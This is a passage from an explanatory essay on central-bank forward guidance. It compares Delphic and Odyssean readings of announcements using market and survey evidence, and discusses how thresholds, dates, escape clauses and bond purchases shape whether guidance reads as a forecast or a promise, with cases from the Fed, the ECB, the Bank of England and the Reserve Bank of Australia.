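The two methods based on share prices agree fairly well. The rank correlation is 0.69 between Jarociński's Odyssean series and one version of the policy news that he and Karadi had measured, and 0.77 between his Delphic series and their information news. A value of 1 would mean that both series put all announcements in the same order. Since both methods use share prices, their agreement is not fully independent confirmation. Andrade and Ferroni's dates cannot be compared with Jarociński's because the two studies cover different central banks.

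Jarociński found that the mid-2013 date announced in August 2011 produced the largest Delphic surprise he measured between 2009 and 2019. That fits the statement's wording and the accounts of the journalists and analysts who heard a gloomy forecast. But his window closed 20 minutes after the announcement. By the end of the day, shares had rallied and bond yields had fallen, a combination that would look Odyssean to anyone who used the whole day. A short window captures only investors' first reaction, and in this case they seem to have changed their minds later or responded to other good news.

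In January 2001 the Fed cut its rate between scheduled meetings, and shares jumped by 4 percent. The poor man's rule would count this reaction entirely as policy, because shares rose after a surprise cut. Jarociński splits it into an ordinary rate cut and the largest Delphic surprise in his data. Investors thought a recession had become less likely, so they expected higher rates later. The methods also differ over 17 September 2015, when the Fed left its rate unchanged although some investors had expected an increase. Swanson's method, which doesn't separate Delphic from Odyssean guidance, shows a major guidance surprise, while Jarociński attributes most of the reaction to the decision about the current rate.

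Such differences matter because few announcements contain much information. *Announcement-Specific Decompositions of Unconventional Monetary Policy Shocks & Their Macroeconomic Effects* (Lewis, 2019) uses changes in volatility during the day to estimate a separate split for each Fed announcement. Only a handful of announcements between 2007 and 2018 produced significant surprises.

### Risk, slow markets and misread rules

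The price of an inflation-linked swap reflects both expected inflation and a risk premium. Suppose that in the worked example investors became less afraid of high inflation, and that this alone lowered the swap price by 2 basis points. Expected inflation would then have risen by 1 basis point instead of falling by 1. With *a* and *b* at 0.5, the split would change from 3 Odyssean and 5 Delphic to 5 Odyssean and 3 Delphic, so a shift in the premium too small to notice would have reversed the conclusion. Andrade and Ferroni mention work by Cieslak and Schrimpf, who used share prices together with short-term and long-term interest rates to measure changes in the risk premium separately.

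Thin trading is another source of error. Andrade and Ferroni chose inflation-linked swaps partly because investors trade them more actively than inflation-linked bonds in the euro area, but swap prices still seem to adjust slowly. In their appendix, a 10-basis-point increase in the path factor raises five-year expected inflation by 1.1 basis points after one day and 2.4 after two. For one-year expected inflation, the estimate goes from −4.3 to +4.3, although the one-day figure is not significant. They therefore measured changes in expected inflation over two days and changes in interest rates over about two hours. The longer window gives swap prices time to adjust, but it also captures the effects of news unrelated to the ECB.

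Investors may also have underestimated how strongly the bank usually reacts, as Bauer and Swanson argue. If a rate cut surprises them for that reason and shares rise, a two-way split counts it as a departure from the rule. Jarociński and Karadi (2025), in *Disentangling Monetary Policy, Central Bank Information, and Fed Response to News Shocks*, therefore add a third category for misperceptions of the Fed's rule, which they identify partly from public news before the announcement. This implies that some surprises previously classed as "policy" involved no new policy.

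Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, study how a central bank should choose an announced path of interest rates when it is unsure how the economy will respond. They show that the bank doesn't have to tell one kind of policy news from another, provided that it can separate policy news as a whole from everything else, including Delphic news. In their simulations of announced paths, a planner who treated the estimates of the economy's response as exact typically fell short of the best possible choice by about three times as much as one who allowed for error. But they treat the announcement as a credible commitment, so their results apply only if the public has already accepted it as a promise.

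### Bond purchases and the case of March 2009

Central banks often announce bond purchases and guidance on the same day. Three of the four recent Odyssean episodes that Andrade and Ferroni describe involved purchases. In January 2015 the ECB announced that it would buy bonds worth 60 billion euros a month, and they estimate Odyssean news of −4.9 basis points. In October it hinted at more, and the estimate is −6.3. In December it cut its deposit rate and extended the purchases, but investors had hoped for a bigger program, and the estimate is +10, as if the bank had announced tighter policy. Andrade and Ferroni repeated their analysis with yields of up to ten years, where purchases have most of their effect, and got nearly the same series. The series is therefore stable, but they still had no separate category for purchases.

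The Fed's purchase announcement of 18 March 2009, which Campbell and colleagues left out of their estimates, is harder to classify as a forecast or a promise. The path factor rose, which would normally mean investors expected either a stronger economy or a stricter Fed, but the ten-year yield fell by half a percentage point, which fits neither explanation.

The purchases could explain both movements. When a central bank buys long-term bonds on a large scale, it can push their yields down even if nobody changes their forecast of the policy rate. At the same time, investors who thought the purchases would speed up the recovery could expect the first rate increase sooner. If shares and expected inflation then rose along with the expected path, both sign methods would classify the news as Delphic. But investors would have become more optimistic because of the purchases, without learning anything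 from the Fed's view of the economy.

Jarociński's method has a category for purchases, and this date has by far the largest purchase surprise in his data. It also has a large Odyssean surprise toward easier policy, even though the path factor of Campbell and colleagues moved toward higher rates. Campbell and colleagues measured changes over whole days, mostly from interest-rate contracts, while Jarociński measured them over half an hour and included bond yields and share prices. When he repeated the estimation without this date, the results for the other announcements hardly changed.

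## Announcements that divide their audience

A market price combines the views of everyone who trades, so it can't show whether each investor heard the announcement as part forecast and part promise, or whether some heard a forecast and others a promise. Surveys record each forecaster's answers separately. In the 2019 version of their paper, Andrade and colleagues used a survey to study the Fed's date-based guidance of 2011 and 2012, and concluded that forecasters agreed interest rates would stay low but disagreed about why.

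### Agreement on interest rates

The data come from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Philadelphia Fed conducts every quarter. After the Fed gave its mid-2013 date in August 2011, disagreement about interest rates one and two years ahead fell to its lowest level since the survey first covered them in 1982. The vaguer guidance of the previous three years had produced strong agreement only about the next quarter.

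*Making a Statement* (Crump, Eusepi and Moench, 2013) reports results from another survey of forecasters. Before the August meeting, 35 of 45 expected a policy rate above 0.3 percent at the end of 2012. About two weeks after the meeting, only 2 of 46 did.

Andrade and colleagues compared surveys of forecasters from before and after each of the three dated statements. They called forecasters optimists if their revisions to both inflation and consumption growth forecasts were above average, and pessimists if both were below average. They then asked whether each group's new view of the economy could explain its new interest-rate forecast.

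They used what they call the shadow Taylor rate, the rate a forecaster would expect if the Fed followed its usual policy rule and could set rates below zero. They estimated the rule from individual forecasts made before the crisis. It relates the expected rate to the forecaster's inflation and growth forecasts, each compared with the forecaster's own ten-year forecast, and allows for the Fed's habit of changing rates gradually. When a forecaster revises the inflation and growth forecasts, the rule gives the corresponding revision in the shadow rate. If the forecaster's actual rate forecast falls by more than that, the forecaster expects extra help from the Fed.

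The table shows average revisions in percentage points. The last column is the rate forecast's revision minus the shadow rate's, so a negative number means extra stimulus.

| Statement and group | Share of forecasters | Rate forecast | Shadow rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug. 2011, optimists | 19% | −0.41 | +0.35 | −0.76 |
| Aug. 2011, pessimists | 29% | −0.38 | −0.37 | −0.01 |
| Jan. 2012, optimists | 22% | −0.37 | +0.86 | −1.23 |
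| Jan. 2012, pessimists | 23% | −0.04 | −0.17 | +0.13 |
| Sept. 2012, optimists | 36% | −0.04 | +0.23 | −0.27 |
| Sept. 2012, pessimists | 24% | +0.02 | −0.36 | +0.38 |

After August 2011, both optimists and pessimists cut their interest rate forecasts by about 0.4 percentage points. The pessimists' gloomier view of the economy explains their whole cut, as it would for someone who read the announcement as a forecast (Delphic). The optimists forecast a lower rate even though they expected an economy in which the Fed would normally set a higher one, as would someone who read the announcement as a promise (Odyssean).

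### How firm the division is

Part of this result is guaranteed by how Andrade and colleagues sorted the forecasters. They defined optimists by their inflation and consumption forecasts, then calculated the shadow rate from the same forecasts, so it had to rise for optimists relative to pessimists. Only the similar cuts in rate forecasts were a real finding, and those would also have occurred if every forecaster had adopted the Fed's date but still disagreed about the economy for unrelated reasons.

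The sizes of the groups are weak evidence too. If revisions to inflation and consumption were unrelated and evenly spread around their averages, the sorting would put a quarter of the forecasters in each group whatever the Fed had said. Five of the six shares in the table are between 19 and 29 percent.

The exception is late 2012, when 36 percent of forecasters were optimists. Andrade and colleagues suggest that some announcements convinced more people than others. But the panel was small, with 45 forecasters in late 2011 and 45 in the next survey, according to International Business Times' *Economists lower 2012 growth outlook* and the Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters See Stronger Labor Market* (2012), respectively. Even if Andrade and colleagues could use every answer, the number of optimists rose only from about nine after August 2011 to about sixteen in late 2012. In a panel of that size,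 the increase is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

About half of the forecasters in the first comparison were neither optimists nor pessimists. The published averages imply that this middle group also cut its rate forecast by about 0.4 points, while its shadow rate hardly changed. By the same measure, it expected some extra help, though less than the optimists did. The forecasters' views therefore look more like a range than two opposed camps.

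The lower bound also complicates the comparison, which uses changes in the shadow rate and ignores its level. Suppose the rule gives a shadow rate of −2 percent and a forecaster expects a policy rate of zero. If better news raises the shadow rate to −1.8 percent, the forecaster still expects zero. The calculation would count this as 0.2 points of extra help, although the Fed is doing just what its rule prescribes. The optimists' result for September 2012 could easily arise this way. Their result for August 2011 is harder to explain like that because they cut their rate forecasts. Even so, they may just have learned that the Fed's usual behavior implied a later liftoff than they had thought.

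Other news may also have divided the forecasters. The first survey closed on 8 August 2011, the day before the Fed's statement, and the next began on 27 October. In between, the Fed eased policy again, and the average growth forecast for 2012 fell from 2.6 to 2.4 percent, as International Business Times reported. If forecasters weighed the autumn's news differently, their forecasts would have diverged even if the Fed had said nothing in August.

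Crump and colleagues shortened the time between surveys by following 27 forecasters who answered two different Blue Chip surveys, one shortly before the August meeting and one on 24 and 25 August. Their growth forecasts fell after the meeting, and disagreement about growth declined a little. Disagreement about inflation increased, while the average inflation forecast barely changed. The evidence over this shorter period therefore supports a division over inflation but not over growth. Crump and colleagues caution that two weeks of other news could have influenced the answers, and that nobody can observe what the forecasts would have been without the new date.

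### The checks that Andrade and colleagues made

The best answer to the sorting problem is a comparison between two periods, with forecasters sorted the same way in both. From early 2009 to the summer of 2011, when the policy rate was already at the lower bound, optimists who raised their inflation forecasts more also tended to raise their rate forecasts more, with a correlation of 0.41. During the period of dated guidance, the correlation was −0.26 for optimists but stayed positive for pessimists. The margin of uncertainty is 0.20, so the true correlation for optimists may not be below zero, but the drop from 0.41 is too large to attribute to chance. Sorting can't explain the drop, and neither can the lower bound alone. It is the strongest sign in the study that the dates changed how some forecasters connected interest rates with the economy.

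Andrade and colleagues also compared forecasters' disagreement with the pattern from 1982 to 2008. In those years, when forecasters agreed about interest rates, they usually agreed more about consumption and inflation as well. From August 2011, they disagreed about the economy much more than that pattern implied, given how closely they agreed on rates. Most of this excess arose because disagreement about rates fell sharply. An earlier version of the paper, from 2015, reports that disagreement about consumption and inflation stayed within its historical range.

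General uncertainty might have caused the forecasters' disagreement. Expected stock market volatility and an index of uncertainty about economic policy both peaked around the time of the August statement, though a broader measure of economic uncertainty hardly moved. But the excess disagreement remained when Andrade and colleagues controlled for four measures of uncertainty.

Their forecasts "two years ahead" also cover less time than the name suggests. They are averages for the next calendar year, so the 2011 forecasts covered 2012 and ended six months before the Fed's date. They therefore show little about what forecasters expected for the period after the slump, when the Fed had promised to keep rates low. The surveys of late 2011 and early 2012 may also have covered different years. If Andrade and colleagues did not adjust for this, it could explain why even the pessimists' consumption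 forecasts rose slightly after the January 2012 statement.

### Households and investors

Andrade and colleagues looked for the same pattern among households in the Michigan Survey of Consumers, which interviews about 500 a month. During the period of dated guidance, more than half expected interest rates to stay the same over the next year. Among those who expected stable or lower rates in September 2011, 5 percent were optimists, who expected better business conditions and above-average inflation, and half were pessimists, who expected the opposite. When asked whether it was a good time to buy durable goods such as cars, the optimists' answers averaged 0.50, against 0.27 for the pessimists. The optimists' average was also higher after the two later statements.

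People with similar expectations about interest rates had different spending plans, but that does not show that the Fed influenced those plans. Someone who expects business to improve will probably think it is a good time to buy a car, even if they have never heard of forward guidance. When Andrade and colleagues sorted households by business conditions alone, the share of optimists rose from 14 percent in September 2011 to 68 percent in October 2012. Higher expected inflation is the usual sign of an Odyssean reading, but these optimists expected lower inflation than the pessimists did. A promise can still raise spending without raising expected inflation.

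Del Negro and colleagues found differences between the three announcements rather than between people. In the two days after the August 2011 statement, ten-year government bond yields fell by 23 basis points, but yields on the bonds of risky companies rose substantially. They think forecasters may have taken the statement as bad news. In January 2012, corporate and government yields fell by similar amounts. In September 2012, ten-year government yields rose by 11 basis points, while inflation-adjusted yields fell, expected inflation rose, and shares gained about 2 percent. That combination looks Odyssean, but the Fed also announced a new program of bond purchases that day, so the changes can't all be attributed to the guidance.

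*Forward Guidance Puzzle* (Del Negro, Giannoni and Patterson, 2023) also estimates the average effect of the announcements on individual forecasts. The method, described in the paper's slides, compares forecasts over roughly a month around each announcement and allows for economic news, changes in asset prices at other times, and differences between forecasters. The average effect was much smaller than standard models predict. A divided audience would help to explain this, since the two groups' responses would partly cancel out. An audience that fully believed the promise but cared little about distant interest rates would also help to explain it, and Del Negro and colleagues favor an explanation of this kind.

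### When a promise starts to do harm

In the earlier illustration, everyone read the announcement the same way. Now let a share *a* of the audience read it as Delphic and the rest as Odyssean. The slump will last six quarters, and the bank promises *e* extra quarters at zero. Each extra quarter lowers a Delphic reader's spending by 0.5 percent and raises an Odyssean reader's by 0.5 percent, so average spending today is:

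$$x_0 = a(-3 - 0.5e) + (1-a)(-3 + 0.5e) = -3 + 0.5\,e\,(1 - 2a)$$

If the central bank promises two extra quarters of low rates and 25 percent of the audience is Delphic, spending is 2.5 percent below normal instead of 3 percent. If 50 percent is Delphic, the promise has no effect. If 75 percent is, spending falls to 3.5 percent below normal, and a longer promise lowers it further. Interest-rate forecasts would look the same in all three cases because everyone expects liftoff in quarter 8.

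The threshold is one half because the illustration assumes that the policy rate is too high in the slump by the same amount that it is too low afterwards. If the rate is too high by *s* in a slump quarter and too low by *n* in a later quarter of cheap credit, a promise does harm once *a* is greater than *n*/(*n* + *s*). With Eggertsson and Woodford's needed rates of −2 percent in the slump and 4 percent afterwards, the threshold is two thirds. If the slump were deep enough to need a rate of −8 percent, the threshold would drop to one third, because every Delphic reader would imagine extra quarters of a much worse slump. Andrade and colleagues also find in their simulations that a deeper slump lowers the share of Delphic readers at which the bank should give up its promise.

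Below the threshold, the bank still has to decide how much to promise. Suppose the slump lasts 12 quarters and the bank again wants to minimize the sum of squared gaps in average spending, including the gaps in the boom. These are the best promises:

| Share of Delphic readers | Best number of extra quarters at zero |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 25 percent | 6 |
| 40 percent | 5 |
| 45 percent | 3 |
| 50 percent or more | 0 |

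If a few people read the announcement as Delphic, taking it as a forecast of a weak economy, the slump gets worse. The bank then gains more by reducing the slump, so it should promise to keep rates low for slightly longer. As more people read it this way, each extra quarter of low rates helps less during the slump but adds just as much to the boom afterwards. Once there are enough of them, the bank does best to follow its usual rule, even if it is fully able to keep a promise.

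The full model of Andrade and colleagues gives the same numbers in the first two cases, 5 extra quarters when everyone reads the announcement as Odyssean and 6 when 25% read it as Delphic. The match is partly coincidence, since their model also includes inflation. People in their model know that others disagree with them, and each group expects the other to change its mind once it is clear whether the slump has ended early. Until then, neither group has a reason to change its mind, because the bank's rate is zero under both readings. For a special case of the model, they prove that the best promise gets longer and then shorter as the share of Delphic readers rises, until it is best to make no promise.

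The first stage depends on what the bank wants to minimize. The table uses only average spending, so one person's boom can offset another's slump. If the bank counts each person's gap separately, the best promise with a quarter of the audience Delphic is 3 extra quarters instead of 6, shorter than the 5 it would promise if everyone were Odyssean. Similarly, when Andrade and colleagues give output a large weight and penalize differences between people more heavily, the best promise in their simulations shortens steadily as the share of Delphic readers rises. The case for promising more to a slightly divided audience is therefore weaker than the case for promising nothing to a very divided one.

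### Doubting the promise but not the outlook

The recommendation changes when the doubt is about whether the central bank will keep its promise. Bodenstein, Hebden and Nunes (2012) study a bank that may break its promise in *Imperfect credibility and the zero lower bound*. In the model, described in the working paper *Imperfect Credibility and the Zero Lower Bound on the Nominal Interest Rate*, the bank keeps its existing plan each period with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with whatever plan then seems best. The public knows this probability. If it is 0.75, a promise has about a 32 percent chance of surviving four periods and an 18 percent chance of surviving six.

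A less credible central bank should promise to keep rates low for longer, because people discount its promise and it has to exaggerate to have a given effect on their expectations. In a simulation of a severe drop in demand, a bank with a 0.75 probability of keeping its promise announces six periods of zero rates, while a bank with a probability of 0.5 announces zero rates for all the periods shown. Bodenstein and colleagues conclude that a promise of very low rates for a very long time may be a sign of low credibility.

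A longer promise only partly makes up for the doubt. The slump is still worse than it would be if the bank were fully credible, and an extreme promise causes a large and lasting boom if the bank never gets a chance to abandon it.

Bodenstein and colleagues reach a different conclusion from Andrade and colleagues because they assume that everyone knows the state of the economy. In the illustration, people who doubted the promise in this way would still expect a six-quarter slump, and would simply expect the bank to raise its rate when it ended. Their spending would stay at 3 percent below normal instead of falling. If *a* is now the share of such doubters, average spending is:

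$$x_0 = -3 + 0.5\,e\,(1 - a)$$

This never falls below −3. If half the audience doubts the promise, the bank can promise four extra quarters instead of two and still raise spending to 2 percent below normal. If half the audience is Delphic, no number of extra quarters has any effect, because Delphic readers don't know how long the slump will last and infer it from the announced date.

Expected interest rates help to show whether people doubt the bank's promise or read its announcement as a Delphic forecast. People who expect the bank to break its promise should expect rates to rise before the announced date, while those who read the announcement as a forecast should accept the date. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, publishes the path it intends for its policy rate. When it cut the rate to 1 percent in February 2009, investors' expectations matched the published path. When it cut the rate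 again in April, close to the lower bound, investors expected it to raise rates much sooner than it had announced. Bodenstein and colleagues attribute this gap to low credibility, although investors could also have expected a faster recovery than the Riksbank did.

In August 2011, almost all American forecasters adopted the Fed's date, at least as far as their forecasts reached. Those who became more pessimistic about the economy still believed the Fed about its interest rate, so a later date would have given them no reason to be more optimistic.

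## Writing an announcement that is read as intended

If a bank only announces a later date for liftoff, pessimists and optimists can agree on the date but disagree about the reason for it. A bank that wants its announcement read as a promise must therefore include something a forecaster would have no reason to write. It must decide whether to say that it is departing from its policy rule, whether to tie the low rate to a condition or a date, how many escape clauses to include, and whether to back the announcement with money.

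A bank that only wants to publish a forecast has the opposite problem, because people may read the forecast as a promise. Australia's central bank handled this badly enough that its governor apologized. In June 2026 the Fed tried to avoid both problems by giving no guidance.

### Naming the departure

In the earlier hypothetical promise, the bank would normally raise its rate at 7 percent unemployment but promised to wait until unemployment was below 6. Whether people expect a long slump or a short one, they learn that the bank will hold its rate at zero while unemployment falls from 7 to 6 percent. A bank that was only forecasting couldn't honestly write this, because it wouldn't be planning to depart from its usual policy.

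The Fed came closest to such a sentence in September 2020. After years of low inflation, it said it would aim for inflation "moderately above 2 percent for some time". It expected to keep its rate near zero until the economy had reached full employment and inflation had risen to 2 percent and was on track to exceed it. Anyone who remembered 2015, when the Fed began raising its rate with inflation well below 2 percent, could see the difference. But the Fed still wrote only that it "expects" to keep the rate there. Two members voted against the statement. One wanted more freedom to act later, and the other wanted the Fed to wait until core inflation had reached 2 percent on a sustained basis.

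Most households missed the change of strategy behind this guidance. For *Average Inflation Targeting and Household Expectations*, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues (2020) surveyed Americans daily around the Fed's announcement of the strategy in August 2020. The share who had heard news about monetary policy rose very slightly and fell back within days. Those who had heard the news were no better than others at identifying the new strategy. The researchers then described the new strategy to one random group of households and ordinary inflation targeting to another, and expectations in the two groups changed in much the same way.

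This is one of the few direct tests of how ordinary people respond to a named departure. It gives no sign that they took the departure as a forecast of trouble, but they didn't respond to it as a promise of easier policy either.

### A condition instead of a date

Suppose that unemployment is 9 percent and that, under the policy rule, liftoff comes when unemployment falls to 7 percent. The bank can promise to wait until unemployment reaches 6 percent or until quarter 12. The two promises are equivalent if unemployment falls by 0.25 percentage points each quarter, as the bank expects. The table shows what happens if unemployment falls faster or slower.

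| Fall in unemployment per quarter | Liftoff under the rule | Liftoff at 6 percent | Extra quarters at zero with the condition | Extra quarters at zero with the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Quarter 4 | Quarter 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.25 points | Quarter 8 | Quarter 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.125 points | Quarter 16 | Quarter 24 | 8 | None |

The date would hold the rate at zero for eight quarters after the rule would have raised it in a fast recovery, but would add nothing in a slow one, because the rule would keep the rate at zero for longer anyway. The condition, by contrast, gives more help the longer the economy takes to recover.

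A Delphic reader can also infer less from a condition than from a date. The reader can infer from "quarter 12" how long the slump will last, but not from "6 percent" how quickly unemployment will fall. When the Fed replaced its date with thresholds in December 2012, it gave up part of this advantage by adding that the thresholds were consistent with its earlier date of mid-2015. Readers could infer from that remark that the Fed was forecasting a slow recovery.

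The condition has to measure what the bank cares about. In August 2013, when unemployment was 7.8 percent, the Bank of England said it intended to hold its rate at 0.5 percent at least until unemployment fell to 7 percent. It expected this to take about three years, but unemployment reached 7.1 percent within six months, although productivity and wages had hardly improved. In February 2014 the Bank switched to a vaguer description of its plans. It had never said that it would raise its rate at 7 percent, but many commentators had treated that figure as the point of decision.

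### How exits weaken a promise

A central bank that promises to keep rates at zero without any exit condition could have to hold them there while inflation runs out of control, and people who foresee this won't believe the promise. Evans's 2011 proposal therefore combined its 7 percent threshold for unemployment with a 3 percent limit on expected inflation. The Committee eventually chose 6.5 and 2.5 percent, so it promised to wait for lower unemployment but to tolerate less inflation.

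How much the Fed gave up with the lower inflation limit depends on its policy rule. The rule from the earlier discussion of the thresholds assumes a normal interest rate of 2 percent after inflation, normal unemployment of 5.5 percent and a one-point response to unemployment. If the bank also adds half a point for each point of inflation above its 2 percent target, the rule sets the interest rate at 4 percent at the outer limit of Evans's proposal (7 percent unemployment and 3 percent inflation) and at 3.75 percent at the outer limit of the Fed's version. Either version would then commit the bank to a large departure from the rule. If the normal interest rate is 0 and the bank reacts twice as strongly to unemployment, the figures are only 0.5 and 0.75 percent, and either version would commit the bank to little.

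The policy that Eggertsson and Woodford recommend raised inflation by only a few tenths of a point in their simulation, so even the Fed's limit of half a point above target would seldom have interfered with it.

The Bank of England's 2013 promise would lapse under any of three conditions. These were if the Bank expected inflation of 2.5 percent or more in 18 to 24 months, if the public's longer-term inflation expectations were no longer well anchored, or if the Bank's financial stability committee judged that low rates threatened the financial system and that other tools could not contain the threat. Each condition is reasonable, but together they can weaken the promise. If people think each has a one in five chance of releasing the Bank, independently of the others, the promise survives with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. In the earlier illustration, a promise of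 two extra quarters raised today's spending by 1 percent. With these conditions attached, the increase would be about 0.5 percent.

The true loss may be larger, because the escape clauses are most likely to be triggered in a boom, which is what the bank is promising to allow. A bank that promises to keep its rate at zero unless inflation picks up or the economy recovers is only describing its usual behavior. Each escape clause makes the promise safer to give but also more like a forecast.

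### Putting money behind the words

A central bank can also arrange its finances so that raising the rate early would cost it money. When it buys long-term bonds, it pays with bank reserves, on which it owes the short-term rate. If it raises that rate, its interest bill goes up at once, while its income from the bonds stays the same. If it has bought a trillion dollars of bonds, each extra percentage point on the policy rate costs it 10 billion dollars a year.

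*Time Consistency and the Duration of Government Debt* (Bhattarai, Eggertsson and Gafarov, 2015) models this idea. In the model, bond purchases shorten the average term of the debt that the government and the central bank together owe the public, which gives both institutions a reason to keep short-term rates low later. The public can see the purchases, so it doesn't have to rely on the bank's word.

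The method works only if the bank wants to avoid losses on its bonds. The Fed raised its rate from near zero to more than 5 percent in 2022 and 2023 while holding several trillion dollars of bonds, and it lost more than 100 billion dollars in 2023 alone. It can keep operating despite such losses because it creates the money it pays with. Purchases also lower long-term yields directly, as they seem to have done in March 2009, so a fall in yields doesn't prove that investors have taken the purchases as a promise.

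### Whether the announcement itself adds anything

Marco Bassetto raises a harder objection in *Forward Guidance: Communication, Commitment, or Both?* (2019). He models guidance as a game between a central bank and the public, in which the bank can send any message without penalty and the message doesn't restrict what it does later.

Suppose first that the public knows everything the bank knows. If the bank would lose so much trust by raising its rate early that it prefers to wait, people can work this out and will expect it to wait even without an announcement. If the loss of trust is too small to restrain it, no announcement will persuade them that it will wait. Bassetto shows that the bank can reach the same set of outcomes with or without messages, so forward guidance used purely as a commitment is redundant.

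The result changes when the bank knows something the public doesn't, in particular about its own preferences and beliefs. For example, a bank may have become more tolerant of inflation, which its past decisions can't show. It can then use an announcement to tell people how it intends to act, provided it is credible enough for them to believe it. On this account, Odyssean guidance informs people about the bank and relies on the credibility the bank already has.

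Bassetto's argument concerns which outcomes are possible. If several are, an announcement might still help millions of people settle on the same one, which could matter a great deal in a slump that nobody has experience of. But his result supports stating the departure explicitly, because the public can see unemployment and inflation but not how much inflation the Committee has privately decided to tolerate.

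### What the thresholds achieved

Femia and colleagues found that investors came to expect the Fed to wait for lower unemployment, but investors would have come to expect the same if they had merely learned more about the Fed's existing rule.

*Can More Public Information Raise Uncertainty?* (Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues, 2019) measured how strongly government bond yields responded to economic news in several countries under different kinds of guidance. Guidance generally weakened the response, as it should if investors believe that the bank will hold its rate whatever the next few reports show. But guidance that named a date only a short way ahead made yields more sensitive to news. The paper's explanation is that investors who rely on the bank's statement put less of their own knowledge into prices, so everyone learns less from the market. This loss can outweigh the information in the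 statement unless the statement is precise enough.

Investors' confidence in the American thresholds proved fragile. In May and June 2013 the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, indicated that it might soon slow its bond purchases. The thresholds had not changed, yet investors began to expect the first rate rise sooner, and ten-year yields rose from below 2 percent in early May to almost 3 percent by September. Perhaps they thought that if the Fed was in a hurry to end its bond purchases, it would also raise rates sooner.

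The Fed waited longer to raise its rate than its guidance required. It dropped the 6.5 percent unemployment threshold in March 2014, as unemployment approached that level, and did not raise its rate until December 2015, when unemployment was about 5 percent. But inflation stayed below target throughout, so the Fed had little temptation to break its word.

The 2017 paper by Campbell, Fisher and colleagues also contains the most ambitious attempt to measure the effect on the economy. They estimated a large model of the American economy in which households and firms look ahead, and used futures prices to infer how far investors expected the Fed to depart from its pre-crisis rule. Then they simulated the years from 2009 to 2014 again, this time with the Fed following its old rule as closely as the lower bound allowed and everyone expecting it to.

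In the first years after the crisis, investors seem to have expected the Fed to tighten sooner than its rule implied, and the economy would have done better without these expected departures from the rule. The Fed's vague phrases, such as "some time" and "an extended period", had not persuaded investors otherwise. From late 2011, after the Fed had started to give dates, the expected departures raised activity and moved inflation closer to target.

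Standard models exaggerate the power of distant promises, but Campbell and colleagues argue that this does not explain these results. In the simulation, however, every expected departure from the rule counts as Odyssean, whether or not the Fed had promised it. The improvement is also attributed to a period that began with the dated statements, which were worded as forecasts. The simulation therefore supports the view that expecting looser policy from the Fed helped the economy, but it does not show which words, if any, created that expectation.

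### Forecasting one's own interest rate

Several central banks publish forecasts of their own interest rates without meaning them as promises. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand began in 1997, Norway's Norges Bank in 2005 and Sweden's Riksbank in 2007. Each bank publishes a path that usually covers about three years, and revises it several times a year. The Riksbank states that its path is a forecast and not a promise.

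People probably learn more from the regular revisions than from that sentence. Norges Bank also explains each revision, showing how much of the change came from factors such as inflation, demand or interest rates abroad. Someone who has seen the path change a dozen times, always for a stated reason, is unlikely to mistake it for a promise.

Moessner and Nelson (2008) looked for signs that markets relied too heavily on such forecasts in *Central Bank Policy Rate Guidance and Financial Market Functioning*. They found that guidance in New Zealand and the United States influenced market rates, but they found little evidence that it made markets work less well. Investors had reason to be cautious, because New Zealand's forecasts were useful for about two quarters ahead and nearly worthless after that, according to *Interest Rate Forecasts: A Pathology* (Goodhart and Lim, 2011).

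Investors in Sweden sometimes ignored the Riksbank's published interest-rate path. Lars Svensson, a former deputy governor of the bank, compared its published paths with market expectations in *Forward Guidance* (2015). In September 2011 the path pointed upward while investors expected the rate to fall, and over the next year it did fall. Investors had not mistaken the path for a promise, but it had not guided their expectations either, and a gap that large means that borrowers face very different conditions from those the bank had planned.

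Central banks may be less free to depart from their published forecasts than their audiences suppose. In *Announcements of Interest Rate Forecasts: Do Policymakers Stick to Them?*, Mirkov and Natvik (2016) estimated policy rules for New Zealand and Norway that allow for a reluctance to depart from the last published path. They found that both banks' decisions seemed to follow their most recent forecast more closely than economic conditions alone would justify. If so, a public forecast becomes a partial, unintended commitment, and investors are right to treat it as slightly binding.

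Since January 2012, the Fed has published a dot plot in which each dot shows the policy rate that one unnamed Committee member considers appropriate at the end of a given year. Members do not vote on the dots, and each relies on his or her own view of the economy and of good policy. The Committee has therefore not agreed on the median dot as a plan or a forecast, though the press usually reports it as one. In December 2021, the median dot for the end of 2022 was 0.9 percent, but the actual rate was above 4 percent because inflation turned out far higher than the members expected. Households could not have safely relied on the dots when borrowing, but few households follow them.

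### "2024 at the earliest"

The Reserve Bank of Australia's guidance reached a much wider public. From early 2021, its statements said that the board would not raise its interest rate, then 0.1 percent, "until actual inflation is sustainably within the 2 to 3 per cent target range". The board did not expect this to happen "until 2024 at the earliest".

The first sentence is close to a promise by the five questions about wording. Its subject is the board, its verb is "will not", and it gives a condition for ending the low rate. It also implies a departure from past practice, since the bank had previously acted on its forecasts of inflation and now undertook to wait for actual inflation. The second sentence is a forecast of when the condition would be met. The year was much more useful than the condition to Australians who were thinking about a mortgage, and many of them took the year as the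 promise.

The bank had strengthened this reading by buying government bonds since March 2020 to hold down the three-year yield. It later aimed for a yield of 0.1 percent on the bond that matured in April 2024. An investor could reasonably think that a bank buying bonds at that price did not expect to raise its rate before April 2024. Putting money behind a promise can make it credible, but here the purchases made a forecast look like a promise. The bank gave up the target in November 2021, after investors had sold the bond heavily and its yield had jumped.

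Inflation was about 5 percent when the bank raised its interest rate in May 2022, and by the end of the year the bank had raised the rate to 3.1 percent. In November the governor, Philip Lowe, told a Senate committee he was sorry if people had listened to the bank, acted on what it said and now regretted it. He thought the bank had not made its caveats clear enough. The bank's *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* (2022) similarly concluded that public discussion had focused on the date and neglected the conditions. The bank decided it would not always give guidance in future.

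The Australian statement worked poorly for a mixed audience. Professional investors had begun to doubt the date well before the rate rose, and by late 2021 market prices implied increases in 2022. The people who relied on the date were borrowers who didn't watch those prices. To avoid this, a forecaster would do better to leave out the year, or to publish it beside a scenario in which inflation rises quickly and the rate goes up much sooner.

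### The Fed stops giving guidance

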